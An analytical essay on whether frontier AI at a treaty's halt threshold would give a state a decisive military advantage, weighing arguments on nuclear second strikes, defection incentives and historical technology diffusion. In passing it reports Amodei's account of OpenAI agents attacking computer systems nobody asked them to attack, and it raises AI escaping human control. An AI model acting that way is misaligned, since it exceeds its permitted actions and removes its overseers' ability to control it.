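# Whether AI at halt thresholds would give a military advantage

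## Halt thresholds and the claim of military advantage

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies, mostly American or Chinese, train them by running huge amounts of data through specialised chips for weeks or months. The resulting models can write software, do research or work through long tasks on their own. Some researchers want this training to stop before it produces systems that escape human control or help someone kill very large numbers of people. If one country stopped alone, others would soon overtake it, so most proposals for stopping take the form of a treaty.

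A halt agreement is a deal between states to stop training more capable AI once a stated condition holds, usually that AI has reached a particular capability, called the halt threshold. A state defects if it keeps training past the threshold, openly or in secret, while the others stop. A common objection is that states would defect because AI at that level wins wars. People disagree about whether it does, and about whether states would act on that belief even if it were false.

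### What a halt would stop

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. Superintelligence here means AI that outdoes humans at every cognitive task. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in a run), require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. It would also restrict research into better training methods, because they would let the same chips produce stronger models, and allow clusters of more than about 16 top-end chips only in monitored facilities. People could keep using existing AI.

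A ceiling on computation applies from the start, while other designs take effect only after a trigger. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a treaty that would pause AI when national AI safety institutes judge the risks unacceptable. The paper itself, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), reviews competing thresholds, some based on quantities of computation and others on judgements about risk.

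People have proposed fairly concrete capabilities as triggers. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists, listed several in their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. They include autonomously carrying out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses, substantially helping to design weapons of mass destruction, and a system creating new systems at least as capable as itself. The last is also central to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan from July 2026 in which the United States and China prohibit the rapid "intelligence explosion" that could follow once AI automates AI research. In this scenario, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

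None of these triggers is remote. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 that progress had been drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The essay also describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei wants to slow development but says this "does not mean halting". Global coordination is the last of the essay's three steps, and he singles out the difficulty of verifying that authoritarian governments comply.

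### Why military value gets in the way

Governments have so far agreed on much less than this. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that the two presidents want humans involved in major military decisions that use AI, but that neither side has explained how this would work. Such a promise covers how AI is used and puts no limit on training.

A limit on training is harder because it affects relative power. If AI posed only a shared danger, each side would gain from its own restraint as well as the other's. But if more capable AI also determines which side dominates, the terms of a halt lock in their ranking. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that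 offering access to algorithms and time to catch up would attract Beijing but repel Washington, while a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

Enforcement of a deal may also be weak. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, concludes that if no signatory can remotely switch off another's chips, the main reason to comply would be the damage a violation would do to a state's reputation. Finke also expects the signatories' incentives to depend on the gap between the leading state and the next, which the paper puts at around seven months, with the United States ahead of China. If violating the deal really could bring world dominance, the threat of a damaged reputation would be a weak deterrent.

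### The case for a decisive lead

The best-known argument that AI at halt thresholds would give a military advantage is in Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner argues that once AI can do the work of the best scientists and engineers, whoever has it can run billions of copies day and night, and some of those copies will work on weapons. He expects a century of progress in military technology in less than a decade. Robots would then expand factories as fast as the designs improve, so the leader would also have more drones and interceptors. He thinks a lead of one to three years could be as great an advantage as the American-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq in 1991.

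The obvious objection is that a state with nuclear weapons has little reason to surrender if it can still launch a second strike, meaning retaliation with the forces that survive an attack. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would defeat the second strike. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and the mobile missile launchers. Swarms of tiny drones could infiltrate and sabotage weapons on the ground, and cheap mass-produced interceptors could stop whatever the enemy still launched. Finding the weapons would achieve little without such defences, because an attacker that finds nine submarines out of ten still faces the missiles on the tenth.

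In the boldest version of the claim, Aschenbrenner writes that if AI research speeds up enough, "it's plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive", because months might separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones. The first far superhuman systems might give a decisive advantage before anyone had deployed them widely, for instance by hacking an opponent's armed forces and shutting them down.

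Aschenbrenner's figure of a century of progress in a decade means research at ten times its normal pace. At that pace, a lead of one to three years yields ten to thirty years of extra progress, which fits the Iraq comparison. Finke's seven months would yield about six years. To get twenty or thirty years of progress from seven months, research would have to run 34 to 51 times faster than normal, and someone would still have to build the weapons. The claim about months therefore depends mostly on cyberattack and other things a model could do almost immediately, while the slower routes support a claim about years.

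*AI and International Security*, by four OpenAI authors (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), develops part of the argument more cautiously. It considers what would happen if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class missile submarines is first deployed, the science would be fifty years ahead of where it was otherwise expected to be when that submarine retires. The mechanism is plausible, because superconducting sensors are very good at detecting the magnetic trace of a metal hull, and materials that worked at higher temperatures would make them easier to field. But the paper reports no confirmed AI breakthrough in such materials, and it says there are very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science.

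*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this whole position the "dominance doctrine". In this doctrine, AI would automate AI research, and the leader's advantage would then compound until nobody could catch up. The leader would use that advantage to build weapons that would let it easily neutralise its opponents and shut down their AI programmes.

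The second of those steps needs a qualification. If two countries follow the same path of AI progress seven months apart, they stay seven months apart however fast progress becomes, but the difference in their capabilities grows. The leader is about 2.2 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every six months, and 128 times as capable if it doubles every month. That difference could be enormous in a war, but the follower still reaches the same capability seven months later unless the leader uses the interval to stop it or has some other lasting advantage, such as more chips.

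The doctrine also assumes that the leader can control what it builds. Scher and colleagues want a halt because they doubt this. A government that shared their fear would have to heavily discount the military advantage of superintelligence, since it could not rely on the system to obey. Without that fear, a government would expect the full advantage and have less reason to sign a halt agreement.

### How large an advantage

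People who argue about this subject often conflate advantages of very different sizes. AI can be merely useful to an armed force by speeding up logistics, sifting intelligence and reducing the number of staff officers. The force does its existing work more efficiently, but the likely winner of a war stays the same. An operational advantage is larger and changes the outcome of a battle or campaign for some period, as when one side blinds the other's air defences in the first week.

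A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to impose one's will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones, and to keep doing so. Amadori and colleagues define it similarly, as enough superiority to dominate the rest of the world militarily and economically. This is a very high bar, because the leader must be able to counter every rival's nuclear arsenal at once and maintain that ability over time.

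The objection to halt agreements rests mostly on the possibility of a decisive military advantage, because few governments would break a treaty on human survival for quicker logistics. But a state that expected a war over Taiwan within two years might well cheat for an operational advantage that lasted one month, if it came at the right time. Showing that world domination is out of reach therefore does not show that every state would comply.

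### What a defector actually gains

A halt agreement stops training but leaves states with the AI they already have, and under a draft like that of Scher and colleagues, they could keep deploying it. If the threshold is autonomous hacking, at least one party already has a model that can hack autonomously when the halt begins. That model may be very useful to the party's armed forces, and it would be just as useful to them if the party complied with the halt.

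If M(c) is the military value of AI at capability level c, and t is the threshold, then a state that breaks the halt to reach a higher level c gains M(c) − M(t), as long as the others stay at t. A state that already has threshold-level AI does not gain M(t) by defecting. So a threshold-level hacking model that can cripple a power grid is not, by itself, evidence that a state would gain by training a better one. The defecting state also has to beat opponents who use threshold-level AI themselves and may have had years during the halt to get good at using it.

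The hardest thing to estimate is how fast M rises beyond t. Pruet and colleagues distinguish AI whose benefits grow gradually with resources from AI that improves in abrupt jumps. A few months of cheating would produce only a slightly better tool if progress were gradual, but could produce a far more capable one if there were a jump just past the threshold. A jump is most plausible at the threshold for automated AI research, because a model that reaches it can be used to get past it quickly. Aschenbrenner's argument against arms control depends on such a jump. He argues that a secret crash programme could not upset the balance under Cold War treaties, because they left each superpower with thousands of warheads. If a few months of secret AI training could upset the balance, the temptation to "break out" would be too strong for any deal to hold.

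The military value of AI at the threshold, M(t), still matters to a state that is behind when the halt begins. If the United States has reached the threshold and China has not, China has a reason to keep training just to catch up, and M(t) counts against signing unless the deal lets it catch up. Salib and Friedman describe this bargaining problem, which would exist even if AI beyond the threshold had no military value.

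### From a model to a political result

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) responds to Amodei's warnings about a Chinese lead by asking which capabilities the lead would cover, how large it would be, how long it would last, and how a better model would produce military domination. A claim that a capability would give a military advantage has to answer each of these questions.

First, somebody must field the model, which means turning it into something that armed forces can use at scale, with trained people, secure networks, and commanders who trust it. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thought fielding mattered more than the technology. He compared an armed force that cannot absorb AI to a person at a feast with a jaw wired shut. The relevant evidence is how long armed forces took to adopt earlier inventions and how they use AI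 now. Cyberattack probably needs the least fielding, which is another reason the claim about months relies on it.

The capability must then work against an enemy who reacts. Opponents patch software, disperse their launchers, build decoys and go back to couriers. Trials on a cyber range, a simulated network for testing attacks, show what a model can do to a given defence, but less about what happens once the defender has seen the attack. Combat and real intrusions provide better evidence of that, but the evidence comes from AI at or below the threshold, so applying it to AI beyond the threshold is partly guesswork.

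Duration is the third link, and a little algebra prevents a common mistake. Let L be the lead in months, F the time the leader needs to field the capability, R the time the rival needs to field its own version, and D the month in which the rival's countermeasures start to work, counting from the day the leader first has the capability. The usable window, in which one side has fielded the capability and the other has neither matched nor blunted it, is

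W = min(L + R, D) − F.

A seven-month lead still gives a seven-month window if both sides take three years to field the capability and no countermeasure appears, but the window opens three years later. There is no window if the rival takes only two years, or if its defences improve before the leader is ready. Measurements of how quickly rivals reproduce each other's models can be used to estimate L, but not R or D.

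A halt also changes L. While every country is racing, the lead is the gap between the front-runner and the next country. Once the others have stopped, a secret programme gains ground every month until somebody detects it, and the others then need time to restart. A front-runner that cheated undetected for a year could end up well over a year ahead, while a trailing state would spend its first months of cheating closing the old gap. Inspection therefore affects how large a military advantage cheating could give, because early detection leaves less time to build a lead.

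The last link is from military effect to political result. A state can win engagements and still fail to get what it wanted, and a nuclear-armed opponent can refuse terms that its conventional losses would seem to leave it no choice but to accept. Evidence on this comes from past crises and wars in which one side had a clear technological lead, and from what governments say and do about AI. The opponent could also strike first. Pruet and colleagues reason that a state has a stronger incentive to attack beforehand if it expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage abruptly, and Aschenbrenner likewise foresees a "big incentive" to disable the other side's computing clusters before the gap becomes irreversible. A defector whose programme was discovered might then have its data centres attacked before it had fielded anything.

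## Theoretical arguments about superior AI in war

No two great powers have fought a war in which one had far better AI than the other, so people have to predict the result from what they know of war in general. The political scientist Weisiger (2025) makes a detailed sceptical case in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Weisiger thinks AGI would help an armed force make better and faster decisions, but that war limits both advantages so much that getting AGI first would be worth less than most people expect.

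### Better decisions

Predictable commanders lose, so competent opponents learn to vary what they do. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, a random choice among several plans with set odds. If an attacker must pick one of two roads and the defender can guard only one, a defender who chooses by tossing a coin will let the attacker through half the time, however clever the attacker's planners are. Weisiger concludes that even a perfect intelligence would often lose, and would suffer losses in many of its victories.

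The mathematics holds only while the game stays the same. If the attacker's sensors show which road the defender has taken, choosing by coin toss no longer helps, and better sensing is one of the main things people expect from military AI. Choosing the right odds is also hard once there are more than a few options. Poker rewards randomised play, and computers have beaten top professionals at it since 2017.

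Small advantages also add up over many engagements. A side with a 55% chance of winning each of 100 independent engagements of equal weight would win the majority about 82% of the time, and over 1,000 engagements it would almost always do so. Weisiger's main example, Germany's defeat of France in 1940, depended instead on one deception, and the attacking army could have been cut off if French and British generals had understood the plan sooner. An AGI might have identified the best gamble available, but that gamble could still have failed. Randomising therefore protects a defender better when a war depends on one or two large decisions than when it consists of thousands of small drone fights.

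Weisiger adds that today's AI solves hard problems but fails at easy ones, so a military AGI would probably have blind spots for opponents to exploit, especially when it was new. This argument depends heavily on how far AI exceeds people. Weisiger imagines an AGI that significantly outperforms people on average but could still make terrible mistakes in particular situations. The far superhuman systems that Aschenbrenner expects might make very few. A halt agreement is supposed to stop training before such systems exist, so Weisiger's argument applies fairly well to the AI that states would have at the threshold. It is weaker evidence about the AI a defector could develop with another year or two of training.

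Prepared defences are the next obstacle. Modern firepower punishes troops who mass in one place, so defenders disperse, hide and give up ground to gain time. Weisiger argues that no planner, however clever, can get past well-prepared defenders by planning alone. An AGI could find the route with the fewest losses, but those losses might still be heavy. This seems right for an army that has better plans and the same weapons. It leaves open what happens if AI also produces new weapons, and Weisiger accepts that drone swarms or near-total surveillance of the battlefield might remove some of the defender's advantages. But defenders can use AI too, and Weisiger expects well-supplied defenders who do so to become even harder to dislodge.

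Weisiger thinks cyberattack is where AGI is most likely to clearly outperform people. But armed forces keep some critical systems air-gapped (disconnected from outside networks), and Weisiger sees no reliable way for an AGI to get around that.

### Speed, supply and political aims

An AI that reacts faster than any person still needs drones, sensors and launchers, and the enemy will shoot at them. In Ukraine, both sides have answered drones with jammers and simple netting. Weisiger reasons that whatever gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's obvious target, so a force using AGI would need a constant supply of replacements. The rate of resupply would limit what the force could do.

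In a simple model where a force receives r drones a month and loses a share λ of those in service each month, the number in service settles at r/λ. With 10,000 new drones a month and monthly losses of one half, it settles at 20,000. AI that halved the loss rate would raise it to 40,000, as would a doubling of production. Better software can therefore partly make up for low production, but a force with very low production would still be small even with good software.

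Weisiger treats production as a limit on AGI and does not consider that AGI might increase it. Aschenbrenner expects robots to expand factories very quickly, which would make supply part of the leader's advantage. They disagree more about industry than about tactics. Weisiger's comparison with a rival that has advanced forces but no AGI is more convincing. Simpler AI provides many of the benefits of speed, so AGI would add less against such a rival than against an old-fashioned army.

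Finally, a state may win a war and still not get what it wanted. The United States had ample military capacity in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it preferred. Weisiger doubts that AI propaganda would solve this problem, because even the best-written message cannot make people act against their core interests, and people may resist harder if they suspect that a machine wrote it.

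This is a good argument against expecting world domination. It is weaker when the aims are limited, because a state that wants to sink an invasion fleet, break a blockade or wreck a rival's data centres does not need to govern anybody afterwards.

### Why a first strike must be nearly perfect

Nuclear weapons limit what even a complete conventional victory can achieve. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed this limit in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Winter-Levy argues that in disputes between nuclear states, the side willing to take more risk often prevails over the side with more weapons or money. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has limited leverage on matters that Moscow cares about enough.

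To escape this limit, a state would have to take away its rival's second strike. Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways it could try: destroying all the rival's weapons at once (a "splendid first strike"), disabling the networks that carry launch orders, or building missile defences good enough to stop the retaliation. AI could help with all of these, for example by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors to find submarines. But the attacker would have to succeed almost completely, because the rival needs only a few usable weapons to retaliate.

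The defender can also use cheap countermeasures, such as hanging nets over roads, building dummy launchers or playing recordings of submarines underwater. None of these requires AI as good as the attacker's. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, add that the weapons themselves are simple and not networked, so nobody can hack them directly, though the systems that transmit launch orders may be vulnerable. A frightened state could also set its arsenal to fire automatically, or threaten to wreck the climate by detonating a hidden stockpile. Either would preserve deterrence but make an accidental catastrophe more likely.

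Winter-Levy and Lalwani emphasize that an attacker cannot rehearse. Testing malware on a rival's real command network could look like the start of a nuclear attack, and a simulated copy is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system. Lalwani asks whether a president told that AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with certainty would believe it, and then whether the president would risk the country on it.

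The point is strong but narrower than it might seem. A navy can follow submarines for months without firing and check its tracking when they return to port. The United States could test interceptors on its own missiles. Winter-Levy himself says that American forces were rather good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the Cold War. But nobody can rehearse the whole attack, carried out everywhere within minutes, against decoys and tactics that the defender has saved for a real war.

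### What a 95% effective strike would leave

A summary of the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* uses the example of a first strike that is 95% effective. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads, so such a strike would leave about 30. Some of those might be in storage or have no missile left to carry them, but each one that reached a city could destroy much of it.

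To have a 90% chance of destroying all 600 warheads, an attacker would need a 99.98% chance of destroying each one, assuming their fates were independent. In practice, their fates are linked. If one submarine escapes, all its warheads escape too, and a decoy that works against the attacker's sensors in one place may work everywhere.

"95% effective" can therefore describe very different risks. A strike that always destroyed 95% of the 600 warheads would leave 30. A strike with a 95% chance of destroying all of them and a 5% chance of destroying none would also leave 30 on average, but the attacker would face either no warheads or all 600. A reckless leader might accept the second strike's risk but refuse the first strike because it would mean the certain loss of several cities.

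People also disagree about how much the surviving weapons matter. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think a strike that leaves 10% of the Russian or Chinese arsenal is worthless, because the retaliation would still be devastating. American policy has long followed another view, called damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, the ability to destroy 95% of an arsenal would be valuable even if nobody used it, because it would make threats in a crisis more believable. I think this weakens the claim that only a perfect strike matters, but it supports a bargaining advantage that falls well short of control over the rival.

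### Technical conditions for a decisive advantage

According to Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a forthcoming manuscript by Coates concludes that technical conditions make a state unlikely to gain a decisive strategic advantage from being the only one with powerful AI. The central condition for such an advantage, for which they cite Coates and others, is that the expected harm from retaliation must fall below an unacceptable level. Expected harm depends on both the chance of retaliation and the damage it would do, so even a small chance of losing many cities may be too much.

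Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, breaks the problem into six requirements. The list is not Coates's, but it shows what reducing retaliation to that level would require. The obstacles in the last column come from Pimpale and from Winter-Levy and Lalwani.

| Requirement | What the attacker must do | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress launch on warning | Hit or confuse the rival before its leaders can order retaliation | Early-warning systems, airborne command posts, automatic retaliation |
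| Destroy submarines | Track every submarine at sea and sink them all within minutes | Seawater blocks radar, and one submarine can carry up to 200 warheads |
| Destroy mobile launchers | Know where every launcher is at the moment of attack | Tunnels, netting, dummy vehicles, constant movement |
| Destroy silos | Score almost a direct hit on each one | Silos can fire quickly, and the rival can build more |
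| Stop surviving missiles | Intercept whatever the strike missed | Decoys, mass launches, nuclear torpedoes, smuggled bombs |
| Overcome the nuclear taboo | Be willing to start a nuclear war | Fallout that could kill millions |

If each requirement had an independent 90% chance of success, an attacker would meet all six only 53% of the time. But an attacker that missed a launcher could still succeed if its missile defence were good, which makes missile defence especially important. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale's earlier and longer version of the argument, counts 44 American interceptors, each with a 55% chance of a hit. If 30 warheads survived and there were no decoys, 14 would face two interceptors each, 16 would face one, and about ten would get through.

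A decisive strategic advantage would also have to hold against the other nuclear states. Pimpale notes that NATO membership would commit Britain and France to respond to a Chinese attack on the United States, though it is unclear whether they would do so.

### The case for a disarming strike

Pimpale thinks an AI lead could nevertheless make a disarming strike feasible, arguing that deterrence has lasted because the six requirements are too expensive to meet, not because they are physically impossible. In this argument, AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s by automating most of the design, testing, paperwork and management behind it. A state with much better AI could then afford several very large projects at once, while its rival still paid the old prices.

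The projects build on known technology. Moving submarines sometimes leave surface wakes that radar satellites can detect, and satellites with lasers might find submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines. The radar satellites could also watch for mobile launchers. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit (about 100,000 in the longer version) would shoot down any missiles that survived. Missiles accurate to within a few metres could use much smaller warheads to destroy silos. Pimpale estimates that this could reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which might make a leader more willing to order a strike.

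Surprise would make the attack easier. Pimpale points out that in peacetime, Russian and Chinese mobile launchers sit in garrisons and most missile submarines are in port, so the attacker would have to find only a handful of submarines at sea. Missiles fired from near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders might need more than fifteen to assess the warning and order a response. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026), a study of weapons that approach their targets from orbit, partly supports this concern. It describes an attack that destroys most American nuclear forces as extremely hard to imagine, but identifies the killing of the president and other leaders before they can order retaliation as a particular worry.

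This argument is a serious reply to the sceptics. AI would make supplies cheaper, which answers Weisiger's point about supply, and a first strike would have less need to be perfect because interceptors would deal with the weapons that survived it. The argument also doesn't depend on superintelligence or better robots.

The tenfold figure is less well supported. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and development takes 28–48% of spending, and sales and administration another 21–22%. If AI made all of that free, 31–51% of the cost would remain, and the hardware would be only two to three times cheaper. For a tenfold cut, AI would also have to remove about two-thirds to four-fifths of the cost of manufacturing and launch. Some of that is possible, because the price of components also includes engineering. For example, Pimpale notes that a satellite's star tracker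 can cost over $100,000 but contain parts worth a few thousand. Larger production runs would also help, but factory labour, materials and fuel would still cost money.

The argument then depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to counter each dollar the other spends. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million, and AI cuts the cost of the interceptor that stops it a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. The tenfold cut in the forecast would bring the interceptor down only to $1 million, the same as the missile, and the two sides would spend equally only if one interceptor reliably stopped one missile.

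A defence in orbit would need many more interceptors, because most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18, a long-range missile, soon after launch. 100,000 interceptors could therefore stop about 60 such missiles fired together from one area, and fewer if the missiles climbed faster. That might be enough to stop the missiles that survived a very successful first strike. But each missile the rival added to the same salvo would require another 1,600 interceptors, which would cost $160 million even at $100,000 each. Interceptors that strike later in a missile's flight have more time to reach it, but they also face decoys. The defence would therefore work only if the first strike had already destroyed nearly all of the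 rival's weapons.

### Time, production and warning

Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient lead would take two to five years to build a disarming capability. Building 100,000 interceptors in that time would require producing 55 to 137 a day. By comparison, SpaceX took more than six years to launch its first 10,000 Starlink satellites. At Pimpale's illustrative prices, the interceptors would cost $1 trillion, or $100 billion with a tenfold saving. A superpower could probably afford $100 billion, but launches would cost extra and satellites in low orbits need regular replacement.

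AI would speed up some parts of this work more than others. Pimpale invokes Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a job that stay slow limit how much faster the whole can become. If AI did 80% of a weapons programme instantly and the remaining 20% took as long as before, the programme would go only five times faster. Flight tests, factory construction and launches are likely to stay slow.

The longer construction takes, the more warning the rival gets. The rival can undermine the system without copying it, by building more missiles, digging tunnels or keeping more submarines at sea. The fielding time F is at least 24 months, so if the rival's countermeasures start to work in month 18, there is no usable window, however large the lead. Pimpale replies that the rival would pay more for each new weapon than the leader paid to defeat it, and the longer version adds that better AI would let the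 attacker adapt faster. The attacker might also disguise its weapons, for example as data centres in space. But the argument seems to me weakest here, because a strike is easiest against a rival that suspects nothing, and a project of this size gives the rival many reasons for suspicion.

### Whether threshold-level AI would be enough

Pimpale's scenario requires only AI that can work around the clock and automate most programming and almost all low-expertise office work. AI that could automate AI research would probably meet that description. If a halt agreement let states keep using existing models, a state could start work on the satellites and interceptors without breaking the agreement.

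But the scenario also requires a rival with much worse AI. If both sides have threshold-level models, costs fall for both. A tenfold saving on each side would cut the price of the interceptor from $10 million to $1 million and the missile from $1 million to $100,000, so defence would still cost ten times as much as attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues more generally that very advanced AI might give a decisive advantage over a rival with today's AI, but not over a rival only slightly behind.

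A defector would therefore have to train far beyond the threshold, then keep its lead through years of construction, to disarm a rival that had stopped there. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* judges that the United States could "probably not" overcome China's deterrent even after winning the race to AGI, because China has its own AI industry and could use the time to protect its weapons. Russia is in a worse position because it has a large arsenal but very little AI industry. A halt between the United States and China could leave it exposed to models that both already had.

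A sudden jump in capability, perhaps from automated AI research, could shorten the process. Winter-Levy points out that a state's rivals might not notice if AI merely made better use of the satellite images and intercepted signals the state already collected. They would see no new satellites and have no obvious moment to disperse their launchers. He still expects testing, military planning and political approval to lag well behind the technology, but he and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could change their conclusion.

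A defector could also gain a lot while nuclear deterrence held. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance, from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state subdues its rivals with cyberweapons or advanced drones but leaves their nuclear forces intact. Goldstein and Salib expect the side with AGI to do much better in proxy wars, where neither nuclear power has enough at stake to threaten a nuclear strike. They doubt, for instance, that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. They think a United States that lost the race to AGI could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the world.

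## Historical studies of technological leads in war

The value of a military lead in AI depends on how quickly armed forces absorb a new technology and how quickly their rivals respond. Historians and political scientists have studied both for inventions from the battleship to the atomic bomb. They have only a handful of cases and disagree about some of them, but the cases show what takes up the time between an invention and a victory.

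### Electricity and the slow spread of general inventions

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, like the steam engine, electricity or the computer, rather than a single weapon of the kind most studies of military innovation examine. Such technologies keep improving, find uses almost everywhere, and have their full effect only after people have changed many other things to make use of them. Ding and Dafoe therefore expect their military effects to be broad, to come partly through higher industrial output, and to take a long time to appear. They test this on the electrification of armies and navies from the late nineteenth century to the Second World War.

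Militaries were slow to adopt radio. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had wireless telegraphs by 1900, but the Royal Navy did not have even a patchy worldwide network until 1914. Germany fully equipped its air force with radio only in 1938, fifty years after Hertz's demonstration. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. A shortage of skills also contributed to the delay. By May 1945, the British army corps that maintained electrical and mechanical equipment had 158,000 officers and men.

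Popular writers also guessed wrong about electricity, expecting rays that would destroy whole armies. Armed forces instead got better gunnery, searchlights, codebreaking and far more productive factories. Britain had 154 aeroplanes at the start of the First World War and was building 30,000 a year by the end. A government considering whether to defect from a halt would be making a similar guess about AI that nobody has built.

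Ding and Dafoe also conclude that states with a strong civilian industry in the technology gain the most. Russia was the first country to jam enemy radio in combat, in 1904, and its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent officers to study them. But its electrical industry depended on foreign suppliers. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones, and the Germans intercepted detailed Russian marching orders and took about 100,000 prisoners. To check whether Russia was simply behind in everything, Ding and Dafoe compare it with Britain in submarines, a narrower technology from the same period, and find a much smaller gap. The check is clever, but it covers only one pair of countries, and poor generalship also contributed to the defeat at Tannenberg.

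Ding and Dafoe estimate that AI could take until around the 2050s to spread through armed forces as a whole if it follows electricity's timetable, counting from the deep-learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s. Individual uses can matter much sooner, so a state doesn't need to transform its whole military to gain an advantage in one campaign. By one assessment that Ding and Dafoe quote, radio intelligence was the most important single factor in defeating German submarines in the First World War, when many armed forces had barely electrified.

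### Cost and organisation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz explains more generally who gains from an innovation. According to his adoption-capacity theory, to adopt an innovation an armed force needs enough money and enough ability to reorganise itself. How much money it needs depends on what each unit costs and whether civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. Its ability to reorganise depends on how broadly it defines its main task, how much it experiments, and how entrenched its habits are.

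To adopt aircraft carriers, a navy has to pay for the ships and rebuild its tactics and careers around aviation, so very few have managed it. Britain pioneered the carrier but lost its lead to the United States and Japan between the wars. Nuclear weapons are expensive but, in Horowitz's account, require less reorganisation. Suicide bombing costs little but requires deep reorganisation, and long-established groups such as the Provisional IRA did not take it up, while newer groups did. The theory predicts that expensive innovations favour rich states, while cheap ones that require deep reorganisation give newcomers a chance to overtake established powers. A lead should last longest when an innovation is expensive and also requires deep reorganisation.

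AI is hard to place in this scheme. Horowitz wrote in 2018, as quoted by Ding and Dafoe, that AI could spread quickly and narrow the gap between armed forces if commercial companies continue to lead its development and military uses resemble civilian ones. He said the opposite could happen if the most important uses came from purely military research, or if computing became too expensive for most countries. Ding and Dafoe think he and others overrate the levelling effect, because acquiring a technology such as electricity is not enough to spread its use throughout an army.

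This disagreement is partly about different stages, since a rival can get a model quickly and still take years to use it well. Suppose two countries get the same model on the same day, and one needs three years to field it while the other needs eight. The faster country would have an advantage for up to five years, if no countermeasure appears, even though it had no lead in AI. A state that was better at adoption could therefore gain such an advantage without violating a halt agreement.

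### Why advanced weapons became hard to copy

A military lead would not last long if rivals could easily copy the leader's weapons. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that copying used to be easy but no longer is. It compares Germany's imitation of the British battleship Dreadnought, which entered service in 1906, with China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter.

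Germany caught up with Britain in battleships within three to five years, largely because its steel, chemical and engineering firms could apply their existing skills to building them. It did so despite having little more than a decade of experience in building modern warships. Its navy had also neglected research on turbines and long-range gunnery, and its designers kept working on obsolete ships until late 1905. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the two navies' gunnery was similarly accurate, with 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hitting.

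China had foreign investment, a fast-growing budget and large-scale cyber espionage to help it develop a stealth fighter, which it started work on in the late 1990s. Twenty years later, its aircraft was still inferior to the F-22, according to Gilli and Gilli. They attribute this to the complexity of modern weapons. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and a mistake in any of them can ruin the rest. Much of the knowledge needed to avoid such mistakes is tacit, meaning that teams hold it from experience and it isn't written down. Soviet spies learned how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not precise enough to make them. The United States itself forgot how to make one of the materials for its nuclear warheads, and needed ten years and more than $90 million to recover the process.

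Their evidence ends in 2018, and outsiders can only roughly compare two stealth fighters that have never fought each other. China had lagged behind for twenty years, but the Royal Australian Air Force now teaches its officers that China leads innovation instead of following, and that its rapid progress, including two next-generation aircraft programmes, took many observers by surprise.

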